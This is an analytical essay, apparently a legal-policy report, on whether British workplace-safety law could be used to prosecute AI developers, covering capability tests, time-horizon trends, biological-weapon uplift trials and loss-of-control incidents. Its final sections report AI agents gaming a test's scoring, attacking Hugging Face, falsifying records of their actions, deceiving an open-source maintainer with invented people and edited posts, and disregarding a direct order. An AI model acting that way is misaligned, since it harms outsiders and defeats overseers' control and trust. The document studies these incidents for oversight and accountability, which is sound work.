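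In the D.C. Circuit's *National Realty and Construction Company v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1973), Judge Wright, who later wrote *Ethyl*, cancelled the fine. The company already had a policy against riding on equipment, and the government had not shown what else the company should have done or that it would have helped. Wright thought it quite likely that the company could have prevented such rides, but he would not let the government fill the gap in its evidence after the hearing. In Britain, section 40 would have required the company to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

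Wright also said that a company can break the duty before anyone behaves dangerously, since its safety programme may already be visibly inadequate. But the programme does not have to guard against conduct "so idiosyncratic and implausible in motive or means" that conscientious experts in the industry would ignore it when designing one. Wright was writing about employees, but if a British court used the same test for misuse of AI, a developer would have trouble calling a bioweapons plot too implausible to consider, because developers already build filters to stop people from making biological weapons.

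## Do rising capabilities show a danger that exists now?

Frontier models' scores on tests of what they can do have risen quickly. These tests are the nearest equivalent to the measurements of lead in people's blood that the EPA could cite before it limited lead in petrol. A prosecutor could use the scores to show that a model has abilities a poisoner or a hacker would want, but would still have to connect those abilities to a danger that existed on the date in the charge.

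### Better than 94% of virologists

The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the virologists' own specialties.

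The questions are so hard that experts got only 21.1% right on the part of the test that doesn't need images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model. A model can therefore beat nearly every virologist and still be wrong most of the time, and a novice following its advice would not know which answers were wrong. But a novice who asked a virologist these questions would usually get a wrong answer too.

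According to the report, Beam is among the best models on those text-only questions, which make up 107 of the full 279. The report also includes the caveat that the test measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. A second test in the report is closer to the feared use, because it concerns human pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential as weapons.

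Until recently, as METR explains, developers could cite biology tests as evidence of safety because their models did worse than experts. The best models now beat experts on most of these tests, so developers have lost that evidence. But the scores don't yet show that a model is dangerous either, so they aren't enough for those who have to prove that the danger exists now.

### How long a task can a model finish?

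METR's own measure, the time horizon, covers mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They pay skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and record how long the successful attempts take. AI agents then try the same tasks, six times each in the current version, and the researchers fit a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

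P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If b is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long, so a model with a 12-hour horizon would reach 80% at three hours.

A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can work unsupervised. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

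AI time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Horizons grow about threefold in a year at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one.

METR's tasks are now nearly too short to measure the latest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, at about 12. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In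 November, its report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks.

Outsiders have checked METR's method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried different ways of handling the times humans took on the tasks and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

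So the trend is fairly solid, but the figure for any one model is not. A prosecutor would find a reliable figure for one model more useful than a reliable trend, because the charge would concern one model.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published a different kind of evidence, figures for pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a language model first learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki released the figures because he wants developers to base shared safety standards on them.

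In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing between, is the exponential of the loss. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year until February 2026 and by 14% a year afterwards.

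There are less dramatic explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it used little test data. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation. In a forum comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Two broader capability indexes show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

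Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A regulator who watched only loss would therefore have missed the gain in capability in o3, the model that beat the virologists.

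Other evidence points to faster progress. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR then examined Anthropic from the inside and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A defence expert would need to see that evidence before a court could fairly rely on the conclusion.

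### Finding weaknesses in encryption

The cryptography results are harder to dismiss as exam performance, because the models found attacks that nobody had published. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

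In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

In a prosecution under section 3, this would prove a remarkable ability but would not by itself prove a risk to health or safety. The prosecutor would have to show, for example, that an attacker could use such a weakness to reach the controls of hospital equipment or a water treatment works. The developers could also argue that keeping the methods secret was the right precaution.

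### From ability to danger

A simple model of misuse shows how much a test score leaves out. Let N be the number of serious attempts at an attack each year and s the share of attackers who get the model's help despite its safeguards. Let p₁ be an attacker's chance of success with that help and p₀ the chance without it. Then

added attacks per year = N × s × (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is one attempt every two years, a fifth of attackers get past the safeguards, and the model's help raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%. The model then adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.002 successful attacks a year, or one every 500 years. A virology score bears directly only on p₁, the chance of success with help, and even that connection is loose.

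The link between answering questions well and succeeding in a laboratory is loose because laboratory work involves more than answering questions. In a trial that METR describes, AI did not significantly improve novices' overall success at basic laboratory tasks. There is a similar gap in software, where METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program marked it.

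Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger version of this criticism. He compared horizons extrapolated from a general capability index with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. But he is criticising extrapolated horizons, not METR's direct measurements, and he acknowledges the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

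No capability test measures N, which depends on intent and opportunity. Computer crime is common, though few of the people who commit it are trying to kill anyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports an August letter whose signatories expected AI to carry out more cyberattacks, and more complicated ones, "in the months ahead". Would-be bioterrorists are much rarer than computer criminals. N could also rise if a model makes an attack easy enough to tempt people who would otherwise never have tried.

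Safeguards determine s. Testers have good reason to switch off a model's filters, since refusals would hide what it knows, but the public normally gets the model with its filters on. A score from a test without filters measures what the filters have to block, not how often they fail. The score is much stronger evidence of a present danger if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because users can then run the model themselves and remove its safeguards.

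### Tasks that a computer can mark

Sceptics have a reason to think the gap between tests and reality will last. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations.

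Reinforcement learning helps explain the gap. It works best where a program can check the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. METR's November tests fit this explanation. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

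This argument is much stronger against some catastrophes than others. Work on a virus is slow to check, because a mistake may show up only after weeks in the laboratory and the person doing it may misread the result. A hacker knows almost immediately whether an attack has worked. An AI agent trying to escape a test environment gets equally clear feedback, but keeping control of a power grid while its operators fight back would be far more open-ended.

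A model's unreliability is also less reassuring when an attacker can try again. If a model had an independent 50% chance of success each time, five attempts would give it a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. METR's data on GPT-5 suggest that this calculation overstates how much retrying helps. On tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance on that last group was 50% each time, at least one of five attempts would succeed on about 66% of all the tasks.

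The argument that organisations are slow to adopt AI offers even less protection, because a small group of criminals wouldn't need the years a company may take to reorganise its work. Kapoor and his co-authors also call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, so if a developer called one of them as a witness, that witness might accept that there was a risk and dispute only its size and timing.

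### Does section 3 cover the next model?

The trends mostly concern models that developers have not yet released. A court asking about a "present potential danger" cannot convict a company on the ground that its next product will probably be dangerous. The problem would get worse as the case went on. By a trial 18 months after the alleged offence, the best models' horizons would have grown about sixfold if they doubled every seven months, or about 23-fold if they doubled every four. Jurors might judge the old model by the much better one on their phones, and the defence would ask the judge to warn them against doing so.

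The prosecution could reply that the next model may already exist. OpenAI's loss data include an internal model that Mowshowitz places beyond GPT-6.2. Training and internal testing are part of a developer's undertaking, and Section 3 doesn't mention sale or release, so the company can expose outsiders to a risk before it releases a model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this.

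That reply works better for loss of control than for misuse. Criminals cannot normally use an unreleased model, so prosecutors would need evidence that someone could steal it or that an employee might abuse it. Prosecutors would also need test results for the unreleased model, because a trend shows only that it is probably more capable than the last one.

A released model can also turn out to be more dangerous than its first tests suggested. METR notes that outsiders may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. If such a tool later revealed a dangerous ability, the prosecution could argue that the danger had existed since the release, just as the driveway gates in *EGS* were dangerous before anyone noticed. A company can then tighten the safeguards on a model it keeps on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

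Trends would help the prosecution most after it had proved a material risk. Safeguards against biological misuse probably take a team of engineers months to develop, and METR advises companies to build them before anyone shows that they are urgently needed. A developer that watched its models' scores rise for a year and started work on filters only after release would have trouble proving under section 40 that it could not reasonably have started sooner.

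## Do uplift studies show that AI makes mass-casualty misuse more likely?

A test score measures what a model knows, but a court would want to know how much that knowledge helps an attacker. Uplift studies try to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Researchers usually give one group of volunteers a model and the internet and another group only the internet, then compare the results. They can't ask anybody to make a weapon, so they set a harmless task that needs similar skills, or ask for a written plan and have experts mark it.

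The best of these studies are randomised controlled trials, which assign people to groups by chance so that a difference in results can be attributed to the AI. Early trials found little uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 RAND study in which teams planned biological attacks with models from the summer of 2023. Their plans were not significantly more viable than those of teams without AI (p = 0.64). Also in 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students and found small gains that could have been due to chance. Both studies tested models much weaker than today's, so neither is good evidence about current ones.

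### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial that surprised experts most, which was run in a real laboratory in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Researchers gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

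The volunteers worked four hours a day for eight weeks towards goals that came with no instructions. They had to work out which materials to ask for. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from decided whether it passed.

Three core tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it. The P-value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this good for the AI group would still occur about 76% of the time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for the separate tasks.

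| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the others, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

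Too few people succeeded for the main result to prove that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, but only nine people did. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. With so few successes, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

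Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to estimate the risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. For a typical task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was slightly lower, at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

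### Better on paper than at the bench

Novices gain much more from AI on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times. The paper's own figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. On questions about dangerous human pathogens, novices scored 41% with AI and 10% without it. Experts without AI scored 31%, though they had at most half an hour for each question.

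The gap between these results and those in the laboratory probably has several causes. An expert who writes a test question has already noticed the problem and described it in the right words. A novice in a laboratory has to do both alone, and may mistake dying cells for healthy ones. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups in the laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

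The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't recognise. They gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, the only task at which the AI group did worse. Every stage of the laboratory work also has to succeed, so someone with a 50% chance at each of three independent tasks has only a one-in-eight chance of completing all three.

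A smaller laboratory study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), points the other way. Ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make common bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. That is a risk ratio of 3, but with only ten people, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck.

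Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like theirs should record how AI helps people rather than aim for statistical significance. Such records might suit a prosecutor. In *Exolum*, experts explained how the seal on a fuel pipe could fail without estimating how often such seals do. A prosecutor could similarly use a log of a model catching a novice's mistake, after which the experiment worked, to show how AI could help an attacker. The defence would have its own examples, such as the chatbot in an early version of the Los Alamos study that kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none.

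### What have developers found?

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven leading developers to have run an uplift trial with human participants. Others have since done so, but the main developers' trials published in 2026 graded written plans rather than laboratory work.

In the largest study, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, Gupta and colleagues had 527 people with little relevant training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased model and others used only internet search. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones were written with the model. The model made a material difference only to plans for radiological attacks, which use radioactive material to harm people without a nuclear explosion, and it helped least with the biological plans.

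Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if AI improved both plans that people wrote from scratch and plans they were revising, each by at least a tenth of the rating scale. A jury would not be bound by this demanding standard, since a material risk under section 3 only has to be more than trivial or fanciful. However, the developers retrained the model and updated its filters before any wider release, and a retest found that it no longer met the standard. This would be strong evidence both for a prosecutor arguing that the model was dangerous before those changes and for a defendant arguing that it had taken precautions.

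Anthropic tested people with more training, giving biologists with PhDs 16 hours to write a procedure for making a virus that is hard to produce. According to the April 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, the 12 biologists who used the model without its safeguards averaged 4.3 of 18 possible critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. They did significantly better than six biologists with only the internet. But none of them produced a complete procedure, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect one would be hard to carry out.

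Biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The older model was probably not better. The earlier group had four days to finish instead of three, and a few unusually good or bad participants can easily move the average in a group of only ten.

The newest trial has this problem in an extreme form. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how the developer, Reflection, asked 20 people with no scientific education to plan the reconstruction of a virus that once caused a pandemic. Ten used Beam and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, mostly because one Kimi user scored 56.

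Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. Its trial cannot support that conclusion, because it had no group with only the internet. Averages are also a poor guide to catastrophic risk, since a single successful attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe. The participant who scored 56 may have been lucky or unusually able, but that result is far more relevant to catastrophic risk than the results of the 17 who made no progress.

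### Novices or people with training?

Most trials test novices because novices are numerous, so a model that turned them into competent virologists would create many new potential attackers. The case for testing people with some training is that they are already closer to succeeding.

Suppose a novice has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making a weapon and AI doubles it. The risk ratio is 2, but AI has added only 0.1 percentage points. Now suppose a trained biologist has a 10% chance and AI raises it to 13%. The ratio is 1.3, but AI has added 3 percentage points, 30 times as much. With these invented figures, AI would add more risk through novices than through biologists only if more than 30 novices tried for every biologist who did.

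The evidence on who benefits more is mixed. Some of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, although one warned that people may simply fail to notice errors outside their own field. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observes that users who know how to challenge the model catch more of its mistakes, while others carry them forward. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in neighbouring subjects may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. For example, a microbiologist who has never worked with viruses already has laboratory skills that most novices lack.

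Anthropic tested something similar in a harmless exercise about protecting crops from an engineered disease. Teams of biologists worked with specialists in using AI. Graders could not reliably distinguish the plans of plant-disease experts from those of general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team tried it without one.

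Nobody seems to have published a controlled laboratory trial with trained people. METR, whose researcher Luca Righetti worked on the Massachusetts trial, explains that experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and dangerous research needs closer supervision. Evidence is therefore scarcest for trained people, the group a prosecutor might worry about most.

*Chargot* requires a prosecutor to identify the particular risk, and an indictment could concern people with a biology degree rather than the average novice. The results from Massachusetts would then be only indirect evidence for the defence.

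### Do trials make AI look safer or more dangerous than it is?

The Massachusetts trial probably understates what AI can do for a real attacker. The most important reason is that its models date from mid-2025. Its participants also couldn't study at home, and the trial ended after eight weeks, whereas an attacker might spend a year learning to use the models. Many participants used the models badly. For example, two in five never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available.

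Yet the volunteers also had advantages that an attacker would not have. Somebody else had built and equipped the laboratory, bought the materials and divided the project into separate tasks. The volunteers could work openly, and the models they used had no safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues warn that completing these tasks doesn't show that someone could set up a laboratory or finish a whole project independently.

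These advantages made success more likely in both groups, so they don't necessarily make the risk ratio too high. If AI is good at finding suppliers, the ratio would be too low, because the trial left out the search for materials. But if AI doesn't help with obtaining equipment, and most attackers fail at that stage, its extra help in the laboratory would rarely matter. We can't tell from the trial which is the case.

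In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. This undermines a developer's claim that its filters would have stopped a novice. But the participants were answering test questions, and the safeguards might have blocked more requests for help with an actual weapon.

### What each side could say about 0.74 to 2.62

The defence would start with the lower end of the interval, 0.74. A ratio that low would mean AI made people less likely to succeed, perhaps by leading them to pursue bad ideas. A ratio of 1, which would mean AI made no difference, also lies well inside the interval. The defence could add that Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, and that on the measure they had registered beforehand, the internet group did slightly better.

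The prosecution would reply that the best estimate is a 42% increase and that the data are consistent with an increase of 160%. The largest increase the husband's lawyers argued for in *Johnstone*, the garage asbestos claim, was only 4.3%.

Hong and colleagues estimate an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all on a typical task. A civil court could accept this as more likely than not. But if this study were the only evidence, the remaining 14.5% chance that AI makes no difference or hinders the work would give a criminal jury reasonable doubt.

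The prosecution could argue that the jury doesn't need to be sure the average novice benefits, because an 85.5% chance that a product helps people make weapons is itself a danger. This argument is stronger here than it was for loss of control, because nobody denies that good advice can help someone in a laboratory, whereas some experts deny that loss of control is possible. But a court would still want to know how likely the help is to lead to an attack.

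Neither side should treat 2.62 as the worst case. It is the upper end of an estimate for novices using models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues say their results may be unsuitable for estimating worst-case risk.

### From a risk ratio to deaths

Suppose that, without AI, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills 100,000 people. Suppose also that AI changes this chance by the same ratio as it changes the success rate on a laboratory task. Both assumptions are only for illustration.

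| Risk ratio | Yearly chance of an attack | Average deaths a year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.74 in 1,000 | 74 | 26 fewer |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | None |
| 1.42 | 1.42 in 1,000 | 142 | 42 more |
| 2.62 | 2.62 in 1,000 | 262 | 162 more |

So the same trial is compatible with AI preventing an average of 26 deaths a year and with AI causing an average of 162. If the chance without AI were one in a million instead, even a ratio of 2.62 would add only 0.16 deaths a year, or about one every six years. An uplift trial provides no evidence about which starting figure is right, so it can't show by itself whether the added risk is trivial.

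Safeguards reduce the effect. If only a fifth of attackers can get the model's help, a ratio of 2.62 adds about 32 deaths a year instead of 162, and a ratio of 1.42 adds about 8.

The sum also holds constant the number of people who try, which AI might change. In the Massachusetts trial, people with AI were more likely to start a task. Zhang and colleagues found that AI made novices more confident, and that those who were completely certain of an answer were right only about 45% of the time. Overconfidence might lead people to attempt attacks they would once have thought beyond them. Most of those attempts would fail, and some would alert the police, but more attempts would mean more chances of success.

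### More dangerous than what?

Reflection judged that Beam's contribution to biological weapons was immaterial because people could already download similar open-weight models. This is the marginal-risk argument, which holds that a developer should be held responsible only for the danger its model adds to what people could already do. The opposing view is that a developer should be held responsible for everything dangerous its model helps people do, even if they could have found the same help elsewhere.

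The opposing view goes too far, since it would also make libraries and word processor makers liable for helping terrorists. California's statute expressly exempts information that is already public in a similar form, but section 3 has no such exemption.

But the marginal-risk argument depends on what the model is compared with, and that choice can decide the result. The Massachusetts trial used the internet without AI as its baseline, Reflection used a rival model, and Anthropic says in the Mythos Preview card that it measures uplift against the tools of 2023. For example, in one of Zhang and colleagues' exercises, the participants received the key scientific paper at the start, and those without AI scored 58% while those with it scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI's advantage disappeared because nobody had to search for the paper, although mistakes in the instructions also affected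 this exercise.

Comparing each model with its latest rival hides the cumulative increase in risk. Suppose that each of ten successive models makes attackers 10% more likely to succeed than the one before. With the tenth, attackers are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as they were before the first, yet every developer can say that its model added only a little. The "race to the bottom" warning in the Luton Airport case and the sleeping-pill comparison in *Ethyl* both count against judging models this way.

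A fair solution would be to compare the model with internet access alone when deciding whether there is a material risk, and to consider rival models when deciding what was reasonably practicable. If an equally capable model is already free to download and cannot be recalled, withdrawing the new one would remove very little risk, so the developer could argue that withdrawal would be grossly disproportionate. It would have to prove that the rival was as useful to an attacker, and it could not use the rival to avoid the question of whether its own model posed a material risk. No British court has ruled on this, and a developer would argue for the comparison that made its model look safest.

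### What could a court safely find?

The Massachusetts trial alone is not enough for a court to safely find that mid-2025 models made an attack by novices more likely. A court could find that the models probably gave novices modest help with some laboratory tasks, and that a very large effect was unlikely. The case against more recent models is stronger, mostly because of what one developer has written about its own models.

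In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says it thinks the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it cannot say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons, but it treats the model as if it could. It calls the catastrophic risk with safeguards in place "low, but still not negligible".

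A prosecutor would read those words to the jury, because "not negligible" sounds much like "not trivial". Anthropic could answer that it was being deliberately cautious, not admitting anything. Its opinion also rests on limited evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons. But it notes that the tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, much of the grading was subjective, and Anthropic disclosed no independent check.

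A court would therefore have good grounds to find that some 2026 models, without their safeguards, help trained biologists write better plans for dangerous work. Anthropic's controlled comparison and its own assessment both support this finding. The court could not reliably estimate how much more likely this makes an attack. To prove a material risk, the prosecution would still need evidence that would-be attackers exist and could get past the safeguards.

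The prosecution also probably won't find a rigorous uplift trial of the model named in the indictment. According to METR, the Massachusetts trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. METR suggests running such trials every six months. Until somebody does, juries will mostly have to estimate how much a new model helps from trials of older ones.

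## What evidence is there that developers could lose control of their systems?

A misuse case needs would-be attackers, but a loss-of-control case doesn't, because the system itself does the damage. Four things have to happen before it ends in catastrophe. A system acts against its developer's or user's intentions, it does so outside its test environment, nobody stops it in time, and it causes mass harm. If P(2 | 1) means the probability of the second step once the first has happened, and so on, then

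P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

The first two steps happened several times in 2026. A sceptic who had given each of the four steps a 1-in-10 chance would have put the chance of all four at 1 in 10,000. That sceptic should now say 1 in 100, even without new evidence about the last two steps. But a sceptic who had always expected small escapes, and doubted only the last two steps, would have much less reason to change the estimate.

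### 700 agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. OpenAI meant to keep the tens of thousands of agents it started apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a figure OpenAI accepted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

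Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI first thought the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. METR found that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers but expected the scoring program to check how they got them. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the attack was unnecessary even for cheating.

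The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained false records of what an agent had done, though METR saw only small trials of this technique. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents were trying to fool the scoring program and rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

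METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. Their agreement with OpenAI kept them from examining two questions that a court would badly want answered: how training had produced this behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Britain's own test goes wrong

Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier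 posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so Mythos 5 did not have to escape from anything. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. But in others, the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly and targeted outsiders anyway.

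### What did the replays change?

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to think they were, the incident would look more like a misunderstanding than disobedience. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces replays designed to test whether it did.

In the replays for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the agent just before it submitted the malicious code. A long-running agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. A simulator produced all the responses, so the agent could not hurt anyone. Separately,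 the researchers asked the model whether continuing would do harm.

After about four edits, Mythos 5's output more often than not described the attack as outside the task and harmful to a real person. The model still attacked every time after all 16 edits. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A direct order usually worked, while evidence of harm usually did not. The order was in the agent's summary, and it might have worked better in the original instructions. Even so, the agent ignored it in 3 of 25 cases (12%), and a safety inspector would be unlikely to accept machinery whose stop button failed that often.

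Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's behaviour a form of "motivated reasoning", because all its clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let it carry on. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants.

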